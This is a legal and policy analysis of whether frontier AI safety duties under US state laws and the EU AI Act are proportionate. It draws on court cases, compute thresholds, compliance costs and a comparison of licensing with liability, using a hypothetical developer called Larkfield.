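The duties to assess and report are probably proportionate to the danger, mainly because they burden a large developer much less than a licensing requirement or a ban would. But American courts seldom ask whether a duty is proportionate, because US law has no general rule that a burden must match the danger it addresses. EU law has such a rule, called proportionality, though EU judges apply it leniently when legislators act on incomplete science.

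Even if due process doesn't entitle it to a hearing, Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue, can object that its duties are disproportionate. It will certainly have to pay people to test its model and write reports, but nobody has shown that the model could cause a catastrophe. The state chose Larkfield because of its computing power and revenue, and neither measures what the model can do.

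Uncertainty alone doesn't make a precaution excessive. People buy fire insurance for houses that will almost certainly never burn down, but they wouldn't pay half the house's value for it every year. Whether AI safety duties are proportionate therefore depends on how much they cost, how much they might help, and whether something cheaper would work as well.

### Balancing in American courts

American judges do compare burdens with benefits in some areas. They ask whether a law that restricts speech is well tailored. They also enforce the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines, which the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) to bar fines grossly disproportional to the offense. That rule would do little to help Larkfield, since California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.05 percent of Larkfield's revenue.

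Rational-basis review of ordinary business regulation doesn't require a court to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. Larkfield's best chance of getting a judge to do so is the dormant Commerce Clause, which mainly stops states from favoring their own businesses. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In that case, Arizona had ordered a company to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, which would have required a $200,000 packing plant it didn't need.

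*Pike* claims became harder to win after the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. The pork producers who challenged the ban lost 5–4 without getting a trial.

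The justices disagreed about why. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three of them, thought judges could not compare farmers' costs with voters' moral and health concerns. He quoted an earlier justice, who had likened such a comparison to asking "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". The other six thought courts could make such comparisons. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden on interstate commerce. But only four held both views, one short of the five votes the producers needed.

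*Pike* balancing is therefore still available, and Larkfield could try it, but would first have to show a substantial burden on interstate commerce, not just on itself. Chief Justice John Roberts, who would have let the pork case continue, distinguished the cost of complying with a law from wider harm to the market. His example was a 1959 case about an Illinois rule on truck mudguards. The mudguards cost as little as $30 per vehicle, but a truck arriving from a state with a different standard might need two to four hours of work at the border.

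The frontier AI laws don't conflict in that way. A company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports will also meet California's 15-day deadline, and it can use much of the same safety framework in all three states. Larkfield would have a better argument if one state required a test that another state prohibited, or if a filing rule in one state delayed releases everywhere.

Larkfield probably wouldn't win by arguing that the danger is uncertain, either. Gorsuch noted that even the pork producers accepted that states may respond to "imperfectly understood" health risks from products sold within their borders. A *Pike* challenge to the current laws would probably fail, and *Pike* offers no protection against a federal law, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce.

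### Montana's right to compute

A state can limit itself more strictly. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects people's ability to own and use "computational resources", a term that covers hardware, software and machine learning. Any government action that restricts lawful use must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which argues for such laws, describes Montana as the first jurisdiction in the world to pass one.

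This is much closer to a proportionality test than *Pike* is, and it is stricter than the EU's test. The word "demonstrably" suggests that Montana would have to produce evidence rather than rely on a legislator's plausible guess.

But the act binds only Montana's state and local governments, so Larkfield can't use it against Congress, California, New York or Illinois. A future Montana legislature could also repeal the act or write an exception. The legislature did declare that the state constitution contains this right, and if Montana's courts agreed, lawmakers could not remove the right with an ordinary statute.

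If Montana later copied SB 53, the state could argue that a duty to write a report doesn't restrict anyone's use of a computer. Larkfield could answer that the act defines government action to include a "condition, test, permit, or administrative practice" that restricts such use. That answer would be persuasive against a rule like New York's, which bars a large developer from operating without a disclosure statement, but weaker against a duty to publish a report after testing.

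The act also requires organizations to develop a reasonable risk-management policy when they use certain AI systems to control critical infrastructure, and the Montana Legislature listed this among the compelling interests. An earlier version of the bill's title referred to "shutdown capabilities" instead. So even a legislature worried about excessive regulation of computing was willing to require a written plan without first finding that a particular system was dangerous.

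### The European test

In the EU, Larkfield could make its objection directly. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may not go further than necessary to achieve the treaties' aims. Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 52 allows limits on Charter rights only if they are proportionate. A court works through three steps:

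1. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it can help achieve a legitimate aim.
2. It must be necessary, so legislators must choose the least burdensome of the measures that would work.
3. Its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to its aim.

The second and third steps test for different mistakes. A law might be the least burdensome way to prevent a tiny risk and still be too burdensome to justify. Another might have benefits that justify its burdens, even though a less burdensome law would work equally well.

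The freedom to conduct a business is one of the weaker Charter rights. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the European Court of Justice wrote that governments may limit it in many ways. The Court let other broadcasters show short news extracts from football matches to which Sky had exclusive rights, for no more than the cost of providing access.

The EU also follows the precautionary principle, which lets officials act against a possible serious harm before scientists have settled whether it is real. Two cases show how much evidence officials need.

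*Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002) began when the EU banned four antibiotics fed to farm animals to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the drugs and pass that resistance to people. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin. The EU's scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern.

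The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the judges did not require conclusive proof that the risk was real, but they ruled out "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Officials first had to get as thorough a scientific assessment as they could. If they rejected their advisers' opinion, they had to give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The officials had met that standard because they could point to studies, including one on live rats, that linked the use of antibiotics in animals to resistance in humans.

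Segnana approves of having scientists describe the risk and politicians decide how much of it society should accept. A critic could reply that if politicians may set the acceptable level of risk wherever they like, a court can hardly ever find that they went too far. Requiring a serious assessment partly answers this criticism, because politicians must then show what they knew.

The evidence was weaker in the European Court of Justice's *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010). Afton made MMT, a manganese additive that raises the octane level of gasoline. EU legislators limited it to 6 milligrams of manganese per liter of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. No public or independent body had assessed its health effects, and industry studies reached very different conclusions depending on whether carmakers or MMT producers ran them.

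The European Court of Justice upheld the limits. It held that legislators could act before anyone had fully established whether the risks were real or how serious they were. The limits were also temporary. The law required the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to develop a test method and assess the risks, and legislators could then revise the limits. Afton objected that no science supported the exact figures, but the judges replied that nobody could calculate a precise limit while the nature of the harm remained uncertain.

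Gas stations also had to display the words "Contains metallic additives" at the pump. The judges upheld that duty separately because it helped drivers protect their cars and because less than 0.1 percent of fuel sold in the EU contained such additives. They asked whether the label was a manifestly inappropriate way to inform consumers, whereas an American court would probably have begun by asking whether it was compelled speech.

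### The AI Act's systemic-risk duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest model-level duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, developers of these models have four duties:

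- evaluate the model;
- assess and reduce its risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties go further than the American ones. Developers must both describe and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

The AI Act also lets a developer argue that its model is an exception, which the American laws don't. Once a model reaches the threshold, or the developer learns that it will, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. It may submit evidence that, because of its particular characteristics, the model doesn't pose systemic risks. If the Commission rejects that argument, the duties apply. The developer can ask for a new assessment six months after a formal designation, and it can challenge the Commission's decision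 in court.

This right makes the threshold easier to defend as proportionate, though it may be worth less than it seems. Larkfield would have to evaluate its model to get good evidence that the model is safe, so it might escape the continuing duties only after doing much of the work they require.

Larkfield would probably still lose a proportionality challenge. The duties are suitable because a developer that tests for a dangerous ability is more likely to find it. Larkfield could argue that they are unnecessary because voluntary testing would be enough, but a court could reasonably doubt that every company would volunteer. The code of practice calls for outside evaluators, but it eases the burden by excusing a developer that can't find qualified experts or whose model is similar to one already considered safe.

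Larkfield's best argument would use *Pfizer*. The Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and legislators added the systemic-risk duties later, so they may have had no official study of what these duties would cost or achieve. But in *Afton*, the Commission's impact assessment had not recommended any numerical limit on MMT, and the judges held that legislators could go beyond it, provided they showed that they had considered the relevant facts.

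EU courts normally judge a law by what its makers knew when they adopted it, so the incidents of 2026 might not make up for evidence missing from the 2024 record. That record was stronger on cyberattacks and weapons than on loss of control. A court could find the first two risks well supported and loss of control closer to conjecture. Striking out loss of control would make little difference to Larkfield, which would still have to evaluate the same model.

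The outcome has mattered more since August 2, 2026, when the Commission's power to fine these developers took effect under the AI Act. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, 3 percent would be $60 million.

### What a computing threshold measures

Engineers can estimate the computing power used to train a model from two numbers. The first is its number of parameters, or weights. The second is its number of training tokens, the pieces of text it learned from. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

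6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

If a model were trained with more than three times the EU's compute threshold but only about a third of California's, its developer would have to carry out a systemic-risk assessment in Europe but would have no duties under SB 53. The model would be no more dangerous in Europe than in California. The thresholds differ because of how many harmless models each legislature was willing to include in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.

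According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ as of May 2026. On those figures, the EU's 10²⁵ threshold covers about six times as many models as a 10²⁶ threshold. Both counts are probably low, because companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used.

Efficient designs can fall below either threshold. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, training would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, yet R1 competed with leading American models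 when it appeared in January 2025.

A threshold can also miss a small model trained for a dangerous specialty, such as designing proteins. Governor Newsom gave this reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that "[s]maller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". Because the heavier American duties also depend on revenue, a start-up with $400 million in revenue could train the most powerful model in the world and still avoid them.

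The opposite mistake will become more common as computing gets cheaper. In a few years, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations may be far behind the best ones and have safeguards that researchers have long studied, but its developer would still have to assess each new version.

Legislators could adjust for these errors. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk and can update the threshold. An early version of SB 53 would have had California's attorney general propose ways to deal with dangerous smaller developers, but legislators dropped that provision. A pending Michigan bill uses spending instead of computation. It would cover models that cost more than $5 million to develop if the company has also spent $100 million on models over the previous year. That test would include some cheap but capable models, along with many harmless ones.

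A developer can calculate how much computing power a model will use before training begins, but somebody has to test the model to discover its abilities. This is the best argument for a computing power threshold, even though it might seem fairer to regulate only models that have dangerous abilities. The threshold works as a first filter that determines which companies have to look for danger, and a company that looks and finds nothing has not suffered a serious injustice. It would be much harder to justify if every model above it were illegal.

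### What the duties cost

Reliable figures on the cost of the frontier duties are scarce. The best-known official estimate for the AI Act, from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, put the cost of complying at about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus another €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Those figures are for products such as hiring software. Testing whether a frontier model can help make a biological weapon could easily cost hundreds of times as much, so the estimate can't show whether the systemic-risk duties are worth their cost.

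Suppose Larkfield employs 20 people to handle compliance, at $500,000 a year each, and pays another $5 million a year for outside tests and an audit. The total would be $15 million a year, or 0.75 percent of its revenue. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the same work would take 3 percent of revenue. These numbers are invented, but they show why legislators put the heaviest duties on richer companies.

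The extra cost is probably lower for companies that already test their models and publish safety frameworks, as the leading developers do. CSIS reports that researchers at Oxford compared several companies' own frameworks with the EU code and found that they largely agreed. This overlap helps the state argue that the duties add little cost, but it also makes their benefit harder to show. If a company would have done the same tests anyway, the law mainly adds paperwork and a penalty if the company stops testing.

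The duties impose burdens beyond salaries. A report may reveal a weakness to competitors, and safety researchers who spend a month preparing documents for lawyers lose that month of research.

### Licenses, bans and lawsuits

Whether $15 million is too much also depends on the alternatives. One is licensing for powerful models, which OpenAI publicly supported in 2023, according to CSIS. The table uses a hypothetical in which all of Larkfield's $2 billion in revenue comes from its model and a disaster would cause $50 billion in damage. The last column shows how far each measure would have to cut the yearly chance of that disaster to be worth its cost.

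| Measure | Yearly cost to Larkfield if the model is harmless | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and report | $15 million | 0.03 percentage points |
| License with a six-month wait | $1 billion | 2 percentage points |
| One-year ban | $2 billion | 4 percentage points |
| Liability alone | None | None |

The calculation leaves out a lot, including the model's value to its users and the difference between revenue and profit. No one knows whether a report lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.03 percentage points. Still, the calculation shows why weak evidence might justify requiring a report but not a license. To be justified, a licensing system would need to prevent far more harm, and officials would need to be good at telling safe models from dangerous ones.

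Liability looks best in the table because a safe developer pays nothing, so it should appeal to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. A company of any size that must pay for any damage its model causes also has a reason to study that model, so legislatures don't have to guess at a size threshold.

The weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose Larkfield is worth $20 billion and its model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing the $50 billion disaster. The expected harm is $5 million, but Larkfield stands to lose only $2 million on average, because it would go bankrupt first. It would therefore have no financial reason to buy a $3 million safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth the price to society. Victims would also have to trace the disaster to Larkfield's model, and a lawsuit can't help people who are already dead.

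A European court could reasonably conclude that liability alone is cheaper but less effective, and so doesn't make reporting unnecessary. Reporting also supports liability claims, since a published risk assessment would help a victim prove what Larkfield knew.
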